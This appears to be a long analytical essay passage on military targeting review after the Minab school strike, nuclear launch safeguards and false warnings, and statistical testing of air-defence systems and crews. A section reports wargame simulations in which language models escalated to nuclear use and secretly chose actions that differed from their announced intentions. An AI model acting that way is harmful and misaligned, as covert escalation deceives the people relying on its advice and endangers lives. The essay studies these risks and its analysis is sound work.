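**Fresh imagery.** Before a building in a town goes on the final list, someone should check new images of it taken on different days and at different times. An image taken on a Friday or in the middle of the night would show an empty yard at Minab. Clouds may hide the site, and extra reconnaissance flights may warn the enemy, so the staff will sometimes have to postpone a target for lack of images. Even new images would probably not show that families had moved into a barracks if its exterior hadn't changed.

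The analyst in 2019 could record a doubt but apparently had no way to stop an attack. For each target, one named person should be able to take it off the list without anyone's permission, and any analyst should be able to reach that person. Restoring the target should require new evidence and a more senior officer. Because removing a target would be easier than restoring it, the military will miss some chances to attack real military sites.

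The number of targets approved in a day should not exceed the number reviewers can check. If 60 reviewers each work eight hours a day and each target takes three analyst-hours, the cap is 160 targets a day. The commander can still strike 1,000 targets on the first day if the review starts about a week before, because confirmation that a site is a barracks remains valid for 30 days. If the order to attack comes with two days' notice, the commander will have 320 reviewed targets and should begin with those that threaten people soonest.

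A commander under pressure could meet the cap on paper by cutting the review from three hours to one. Someone else should therefore set the review time, preferably by testing how long reviewers need to find planted errors.

The strongest objection to a cap is that the opening attack was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. An Iranian missile unit that survived because its file was still awaiting review could have killed American sailors or people in Gulf cities. This risk is a good reason to review missile units first, as the analysts did, and to accept weaker evidence for a launcher that is preparing to fire. It is a much weaker reason to attack an office building whose record nobody has checked for ten years.

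### The case for more automated checking

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM responded to the strike by tightening its procedures and expanding the use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with this work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

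Software is well suited to part of this job. It can compare old and new images of 1,000 sites overnight, without the fatigue that would affect a human reviewer. It can also search maps for schools and clinics, and find a forgotten note in another database if someone connects the two databases. Even a simple program that compares dates could have found every record more than ten years old.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, ten have become civilian sites. The software flags eight of them and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 990, about 58 in all. A full three-hour review of each flagged site takes 174 analyst-hours, or 22 people working one eight-hour shift. Reviewing the whole list that way would take 375 people. If the same 22 people divided their time evenly among all 1,000 targets, they would have about ten minutes for each. For a short-staffed headquarters, the software could easily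 save lives.

The two civilian sites that the software missed are now at greater risk of being struck, because reviewers may believe that it has cleared them. At Minab, staff reportedly trusted Maven to find stale data, although Palantir says it was not meant to do this. They would have better reason to trust software designed for that purpose. The safest rule is to let an automated check hold a target back for human review but never replace the review that the target would otherwise have had. This rule gives up much of the saving in labour, so a commander might follow it for buildings in towns but relax it for isolated military sites.

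An automated check also needs separate data. If it reads the same database as the targeting software, the records will agree even when they are wrong. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the legal duty to verify targets should extend to the accuracy and reliability of the AI that staff use. In practice, that would mean testing the automated check on sites whose use has changed, including ones that still look the same from above.

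A military may also use the time saved to add targets to the list. If 22 analysts can handle 1,000 targets with the software's help, 375 analysts can handle about 17,000. At the same error rates, the software would miss about 34 civilian sites instead of two.

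## Preventing nuclear launch by mistake

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond, whereas the officers who put the Minab school on a target list could have waited for a newer image. Nobody can recall a long-range nuclear missile after launch, so control of these weapons depends almost entirely on the steps before launch.

### Always and never

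People who work with American nuclear weapons refer to the "always/never rule". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook, explains that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict, because a lock that stops a mistaken launch can also stop a proper one. If a crew needs a code from headquarters, an enemy can stop the crew from launching by cutting its communications.

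The department requires that the chance of a weapon causing a premature nuclear explosion in normal conditions, before anyone enables and arms it, not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. Across nearly 4,000 warheads, the first limit allows a total chance of about four in a million.

Engineers meet these limits mostly with passive barriers. One barrier keeps electricity away from the firing circuit until a person enters a unique signal, which the weapon doesn't store. Engineers also design other parts to break early in a fire, so the weapon can't explode.

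Two further safeguards protect against wrong or unauthorised acts by people with access to the weapons. The two-person rule requires at least two screened people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act. Coded locks prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code, and missile, submarine and bomber crews receive the necessary codes only with an authorised order.

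Other arrangements serve the "always" demand. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) explains that five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Two crews are enough to launch them, even if the six officers in the other three crews refuse. Until 1997, American submarine crews were technically able to launch without an outside code, in case they lost contact with their commanders.

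None of these safeguards does much to stop an authentic order based on a false warning. Crews check that an order is authentic, but this doesn't tell them whether an attack is real. Although the United States requires two people to be present for maintenance on a warhead, the president alone decides whether to launch, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule that decision.

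### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The main protection against a false warning is to compare readings from sensors that work on different physical principles. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within about a minute of launch, and ground radars later detect the missile in flight.

Radars and heat-sensing satellites can each give false alarms for reasons that don't affect the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. Those echoes would not have affected a heat-sensing satellite. In 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds caused a false alarm from a Soviet satellite, but it would not have affected a radar.

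Suppose, for example, that the satellites and the radars each produce one false warning a year, lasting ten minutes. If these warnings are independent, they will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if one false warning in 1,000 comes from a fault that affects both systems, such as an error in the computer that combines their data, both will give false warnings at the same time about once in 1,000 years.

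Even a warning that both sensors confirm may be false. If the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 10,000 each year, and both sensors give a false warning together once in 1,000 years, a confirmed warning is ten times as likely to be false as real. In a crisis that raises the chance of attack to one in 100, the same warning is ten times as likely to be real as false. As with the battery's labels, a confirmed warning deserves more trust in a crisis, which is also when a mistake is most likely to start a war.

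### From detection to the last moment to launch

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out how the United States would respond to missiles launched from Russia. The times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
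| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
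| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has seven of the 30 minutes to decide. If he waits for the radars and they take until minute 15, he has two minutes left. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly gives two to three minutes at best, while the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten. Ronald Reagan thought he would have six minutes, and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time.

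Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. In Blair's timeline, ten minutes pass between the president's order and the last silo launch, so the president would have to give the order by minute 5. That is one minute after the warning teams' first report and four minutes before the briefing starts.

This threat helped create the policy of launching on warning. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, called "a fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer to submarine attacks on missile silos. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, launch on warning and the related "launch under attack" entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

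### Riding out an attack

A country that rides out an attack waits for the warheads to land before it decides how to respond. This removes the deadline at minute 17. If the warning was false, nothing explodes, and within half an hour it is clear that there was no attack. If it was real, the president can find out more about who attacked and what they hit.

Waiting carries a different risk here than in air defence. If the crew of the invented battery do not fire at a real missile, people at the base die. Launching a nuclear missile in reply saves nobody from the warheads already in flight, although it might destroy weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. The main military risk of waiting is losing the missiles in the silos, along with the leaders and radio links needed to order a response.

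Submarines at sea would probably survive. In Blair's timeline, they don't begin to launch until minute 35, after the first Russian warheads explode, even when the president orders a launch on warning. The early deadline therefore exists because the silo missiles and the command system might not survive. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, so it could lose more by waiting.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, advises against giving up the option of a prompt launch, arguing that the option complicates an enemy's planning and so makes an attack less likely. It also recommends better-prepared advisers, earlier warning and communications that can survive an attack, so that a president feels less pressure to use the option. But it describes American forces as already "highly survivable",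 which weakens the argument that a president would have to launch within minutes.

Supporters of prompt launch reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. That is probably true when tensions are low, but it is less reassuring during a war between nuclear powers, when advisers already expect an attack.

The Council on Foreign Relations describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president orders the military to retaliate, but not before a set time. The order would already be in place if the country's leaders died, and the president could presumably cancel it if no warheads landed. This works only if a cancellation can reach everyone who received the order.

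### Four false warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

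Software that simulated an attack, used to test NORAD's computers, somehow got into the live warning display, and engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) says newspapers distorted what happened when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer to run such tests but was refused for lack of funds.

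NORAD officers said later that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. Their independent evidence came from the sensors. After six minutes the satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The agreement between the command centres did not corroborate the alarm, because they were all displaying the same faulty data.

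NORAD's computers regularly sent other headquarters messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally "000". On 3 June 1980, a failed 46-cent computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders doubted the messages because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and they called off further action.

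NORAD kept the system running to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that some crews again started their engines. GAO, the congressional audit office, told Congress in 1985 that in these incidents American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million.

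During one of these alarms, a phone call woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. He was told that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then that it had launched 2,200. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. A chip that turned zeros into twos seems to have produced the figure of 2,200, but Robert Gates, who recounted the story, blamed exercise tapes.

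On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. It had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which resembled the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. By his own account, he distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a war with five missiles.

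Petrov had little independent evidence at first. Ground radars showed nothing, but missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Several minutes later, when the radars could have detected missiles, they still showed nothing. His reasoning about the number of missiles was sensible, but it would have failed against a small first strike aimed at Soviet leaders.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The radar was working properly, but the operators had not received the notice of the launch that Norway had sent Russia in advance.

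The warning went up the chain of command and activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Russian officers followed the rocket for several minutes until they saw that it was heading away from Russia. Russian satellites also reportedly detected no launches from American missile fields. Accounts differ on how seriously anyone considered a response.

### Did one person save the world?

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had confirmed the attack, senior commanders and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they could have waited for radar evidence. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes further than the evidence when it repeats the common claim that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

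Petrov may still have prevented a disaster. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. A confirmed warning would have left them only minutes to respond. Nobody can know what they would have done, but because of Petrov's report they didn't have to decide.

The two American alarms fit the story of a lone hero even less well, because several people doubted them and could check the sensors directly. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, concluded that the country had to keep relying on "the human element" of the warning system. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who regards these alarms as normal accidents, objects that officials blamed a cheap chip for wider failings in the system's design. He also points out that the same people might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing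 missiles that night, or if relations had been worse.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If, among other conditions, the system lost contact with political and military leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets. These rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to missiles in their silos.

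According to the best accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system had people in a bunker, though journalists often call it a "doomsday machine". Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. These accounts, notably David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, rely largely on interviews with former officials. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published how it now works. The original system therefore probably required people to act, but it is unknown whether the current one does.

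The United States once had a comparable policy, but no automated system to carry it out. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised these orders after his senior advisers unanimously urged him to do so.

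The argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy gains nothing by killing leaders if the missiles will launch anyway. Automation may also make a mistaken launch less likely, since a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to find out whether a warning is real. An automatic threat may be more believable too. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats are more credible when humans have less control over carrying them out.

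An automated retaliation system deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Such a system could also act on a false reading when the leaders are alive but cut off. Loss of contact and a nuclear explosion are not independent signs of an all-out attack, because one bomb near a command post could cause both. Submarines and airborne command posts can also make retaliation likely after the leaders are dead, and they leave the decision with people. Countries without a secure submarine force have a stronger reason to want automation, and they may also have the least reliable sensors.

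### What governments have promised

The US defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not define human control or include a way to check that either side complies. France and Britain have called more broadly for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

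The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it does not bind states.

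*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. These states include all four countries whose earlier promises the resolution quotes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider objection to international control of AI. The votes suggest that governments are more willing to promise that a person will make the final decision than to accept outside rules for the systems that inform it. They don't show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

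### AI before the decision

A promise that a human will decide applies to minute 17 of Blair's timeline and leaves a state free to use AI in almost everything before then. Software could classify the heat signals at minute 1, calculate the confidence level at minute 4, predict the targets, and rank the options that the president sees at minute 9. The president would then have seven minutes to question an assessment that nobody in the conference could reconstruct. The officers who approved the Minab target had far longer and did not catch an outdated record.

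Besides saving time, AI in warning systems might recognise a research rocket, find a misplaced launch notice or report that two sensors disagree. Chambers and colleagues recommend better tools for presenting information in a crisis. Banning all AI from warning systems could therefore make some mistakes more likely.

Training data are a particular problem because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train a classifier largely on simulated ones. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed data from a simulated attack, and a classifier given only those data might have reported a real attack with high confidence.

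AI can also undermine the practice of confirming a warning with a second kind of sensor. If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single score, the two sensors no longer provide independent checks, because an error in the model affects both sources. Designers could keep the two streams separate until they reach a human analyst and use AI on only one of them. They could also let AI lower the confidence in a warning but never raise it, although an enemy might then try to fool the software into dismissing a real attack. The Biden–Xi promise does not require any of these measures.

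### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in such a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China and found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

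Payne's 2026 simulation, in which deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive, was longer and more elaborate. Its two fictional powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of the three models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The games totaled 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time. When a random accident in the simulation made an action more extreme, only the side that took the action was told this was unintended.

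At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks that Payne could follow up.

For judging AI advisers, the models' predictions matter more than their attacks. In games without a deadline, their forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 to 149 points on the 1,000-point escalation scale. Some of the worst errors came near a deadline. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, partly because GPT-5.2 had been restrained until then, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that turn. A leader who relied on that forecast would have been falsely reassured just before a nuclear attack.

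The rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret because a model that escalated may simply have been playing the game well. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. In some scenarios, a player was also told that its opportunity might not come again.

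Payne replies that the prompts cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved differently in the same situations. That difference is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how often any of the models would recommend nuclear use under rules in which a nuclear war has no winner. The simulation also had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are few for seven scenarios and three models.

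Above all, the models in the simulation made the decisions themselves, an arrangement that Payne says nobody proposes in reality. A more useful experiment would put experienced officials in the president's place, give some of them an AI adviser, and send them all a false warning with seven minutes to respond. Researchers could then measure whether the adviser made a mistaken launch more or less likely.

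## Testing how often the system and its crew fail

If 30 officials all responded correctly to a simulated false warning of nuclear attack, the true error rate could still be nearly one in ten. Testers of air-defence systems have the same difficulty measuring how often a battery and its crew will shoot down an airliner or miss a missile, because either failure may happen only once in thousands of encounters.

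### What to test

The crew and the machine need testing together, because each may fail to correct the other. In his review of two decades of Patriot tests, Hawley found that the army had assumed operators would make up for known errors in how the system classified tracks, but had never tested whether they would.

The tests also have to be hard. For the invented battery, testers might add these difficulties one at a time and then together, since several things had usually gone wrong at once before the real shootdowns:

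| Difficulty | What happens in the trial | Error it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Six missiles arrive while airliners pass | Operators approve shots without checking |
| Jamming | The radar detects tracks late | The crew run out of time |
| Deception | An attacker flies along the air route at an airliner's speed | The crew hold fire |
| Lost communications | The link to air traffic control fails during an alert | Operators fire on the radar track alone |
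| Mixed traffic | An airliner with a dead transponder strays close to a real missile | The crew confuse the two |

Testers should record mistaken and missed engagements separately. If the battery's log records four failures without their type, the battery could have missed four missiles or fired on four airliners. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which note a failure but not its type can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

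A test that uses only airliners is also easy to pass, because the developer can raise the threat score at which the battery fires. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass its test.

### The rule of three

Suppose the battery shoots down a fraction *p* of the stray airliners it meets. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a shootdown is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

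(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which means *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three. To show that the battery shoots down fewer than 1 in 10,000 stray airliners, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 29,956.

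A bad system can easily pass a shorter test. A battery that shot down 11 of every 10,000 stray airliners, as in the earlier fault tree, would have about a one in three chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the testers would then need about 47,000 trials. They also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because the simple formula doesn't hold if they stop whenever the results look good. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) suggests a different kind of bound for that case.

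Live trials cannot supply these numbers. An aircraft would have to fly off the air route, as a lost airliner might, 30,000 times. At ten flights a day, that would take more than eight years, during which nobody could change the software. Each trial of a missed engagement would also use up at least one interceptor, and interceptors are already scarce. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has probably used between half and two-thirds of its stock since June 2025, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles*.

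Some civilian standards are far more demanding. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies together would take 114 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest".

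The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Software normally gives the same answer to the same recording, so replaying 300 recordings 100 times each provides 300 trials of the software, not 30,000, and the bound is 1%.

A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in particular conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in vehicles, estimates failure rates separately for each situation. Even if the battery has no failures in 29,700 trials in calm conditions and 300 under jamming, the failure rate under jamming could be 1%, and an enemy can choose to attack under those conditions.

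### Substitutes for live trials

Simulation is the most practical way to run 30,000 trials with a crew. If each encounter takes five minutes, ten simulators running six hours a day would finish in six weeks. GAO has urged the Pentagon to add two things to its testing policy: "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a weapon, and continuing advice from users.

But a simulation can contain the same mistakes as the system it tests. If the engineers who wrote the battery's threat criteria also design the simulated missiles, any wrong belief about how the enemy's missiles fly will affect both. Crews may also behave differently than they would in real operations, because operators who encounter 72 stray airliners a day will expect more of them.

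Replaying recorded tracks exposes the system and its crew to real weather, radar noise and air traffic. The recorded aircraft cannot answer a radio call or turn away after a warning, so testers have to estimate what would have happened next. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Recordings also contain only tactics that enemies have already used. If the recorder stored finished tracks rather than raw radar signals, a false track will look like a real aircraft unless testers compare it with another source, such as airliners' own position logs.

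The best way to look for correlated errors is fault injection, in which testers break something on purpose. For example, they can feed a false track into the radar and see whether it also deceives the second operator, who should be relying on air traffic control's data.

Fault injection also needs far fewer trials. In the fault tree, the radar produced a false track for 10 in every 10,000 stray airliners. If testers inject that fault 300 times and the crew never fire, they can claim that the crew's failure rate after a false track is below 1%. False tracks should then cause fewer than 0.1 shootdowns per 10,000 stray airliners. Without fault injection, testers would need about 300,000 trials to support the same claim. However, the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how often the fault occurs, and it leaves out every fault that nobody thought to inject.

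In shadow operation, the crew watch live traffic with the launchers disconnected. If 200 airliners pass each day, the crew will see 30,000 in five months. But if only one in 1,000 strays from the route, they will see just 30 stray airliners, and even with no errors on those 30, the true failure rate for stray airliners could be nearly 10%. No attackers appear in peacetime, so shadow operation cannot measure how often the crew would fail to engage one. The operators also know that a careless approval cannot kill anyone. An enemy who plans to imitate civil aircraft will probably wait until a war to do it.

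Commanders can then allow real launches under tight limits, perhaps loading only two missiles, requiring consent for every shot and closing the air route. They can relax the limits as evidence accumulates. This approach limits the damage from an early failure, and Salako and Muhammad note that other researchers have worked it out for self-driving cars. But a year of faultless operation beside a closed route doesn't show how the system and its crew would treat airliners, because none flew past. The enemy may also study each engagement and return with a decoy that exploits how the battery responded.

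Testers should not add together the failure-free runs from all these methods. If the methods all rely on the same list of enemy weapons, they can all fail to reveal an error in that list.

### What the army did with Patriot's test results

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests in the years before the 2003 shootdowns had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The army's software upgrades did not fully correct this, and its instructors did not teach crews about it. Officials usually dismissed human errors in the tests as isolated training problems that could be fixed later but rarely were.

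The test methods made the errors easier to dismiss. Evaluators focused on controls and displays and relied heavily on questionnaires. Operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it, so their opinions may leave out the system's most important weaknesses. The army also classed soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's own performance.

Crews repeated the mistakes of 2003 in a 2006 test of PDB-6, new software that the army had developed to correct many of the faults. Before the test, Hawley's team saw the crews complete their training events without reaching the required standard. Testers then simplified or scripted events to suit the crews. The likely result is what GAO calls a "hollow test", which satisfies the requirement to hold a test but reveals little about the system.

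Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release, on the promise that fixes would follow. The army's evaluation centre concluded that operators' training fell short of what PDB-6 required, but the request to release it mostly left out the human problems. The army's procedures contributed to this omission. A programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan for faulty equipment, but the centre believed it had no authority to demand one from the commands responsible for training.

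This is an insider's account, and Hawley was arguing for more attention to his own field. But he also criticizes that field and credits the army with later improvements in training and testing. The record still suggests that testers need the power to delay a release, because finding the problem twice was not enough.

### Retesting after an update

A clean test record applies only to the version of the software tested, and to the standard of crew and the setting in which it was tested. Updating the software therefore means re-examining the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects, but retraining a machine-learning classifier can change how it responds to any input. A version that recognises drones better may be worse at recognising airliners.

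Even after repairing a fault, testers can't remove the failure from the count and keep the other 29,999 successes. Later repairs also tend to help less. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and 0.26% after its third. Three more repairs only reduced the failure rate to 0.08%.

Some evidence from an earlier version or environment may still be useful, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a statistical method for carrying part of it over to a new one. The benefit can be small. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its reliability only from about 84% to 90%, even though the new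 setting has fewer difficult scenarios.

For the battery, any of these changes should trigger new tests with a crew before automatic mode returns:

- Engineers alter the classification software, its list of threats or the radar's processing.
- The programme changes the operators' display or connects the battery to another system.
- The air route moves, or the enemy adopts a new weapon or tactic.
- The army shortens the crews' training.

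Other events should end automatic mode at once, such as an unexplained false track or a mistaken engagement by another battery with the same software. A numerical limit helps catch a slower decline in performance. If tests predict that the software will label one ordinary airliner in 10,000 as hostile, and 6,000 pass each month, the crew should see 0.6 such errors a month on average. Three or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in three and a half years, so the commander could withdraw automatic mode after the third error in a month.

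This would leave the base exposed to the fastest missiles while engineers looked for the cause. Keeping the previous version of the software ready to reinstall would shorten that period, unless it has the same fault.

### Delay as an operational risk

On 28 September 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to reduce repeated reviews and speed up approval of counter-drone systems, which include jammers and other weapons for stopping small unmanned aircraft. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat delays in handling requests as operational risks.

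The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Officials can give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If officials don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

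There is a good case for this. Drones have intruded at many American bases, and the DoD Inspector General (2026) visited ten sites where this had happened. People on a base may have no protection while an approval is pending. If the army has already tested a jammer thoroughly, a navy review of the same jammer for the same use may add nothing. The memo leaves the rules for operating these weapons unchanged and does not permit compromises to public safety. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the memo also says that delivering a system counts as a success only once trained operators can use it lawfully and safely.

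An official who wants to approve a weapon quickly may decide that neither a new location nor a software update is a material change, and so treat the use as the same. This is dangerous because a weapon that is safe in a desert may not be safe beside an airport. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, commanders can now also act against drones beyond a base's fence. This makes the surrounding traffic more important. Refusing also takes more paperwork than the published summaries mention for approving, so an official with doubts has a reason to approve.

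The harm from an undetected fault grows with each month of use and can soon exceed the harm from the delay needed to find it. Suppose a base loses an average of 0.05 lives for every month it lacks a counter-drone gun, and the gun has a fault that kills an average of 0.04 people a month in passing light aircraft. Another month of review would find the fault. Skipping the review would save 0.05 lives, but the fault would cancel that saving within six weeks of use. If the gun had no fault, the month of review would be wasted. The Pentagon could keep most of the memo's benefit by treating changes to classification software, firing rules or nearby civil traffic as material unless tests show otherwise.

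Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it changes how legal reviews are handled but still requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The memo does not cover missile-defence batteries, but its reasoning resembles that of Hegseth's wider policy on buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

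### Fewer independent testers

Faster approval makes independent testing more important, but the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees it. That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop work the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

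GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Military Times gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or merged.

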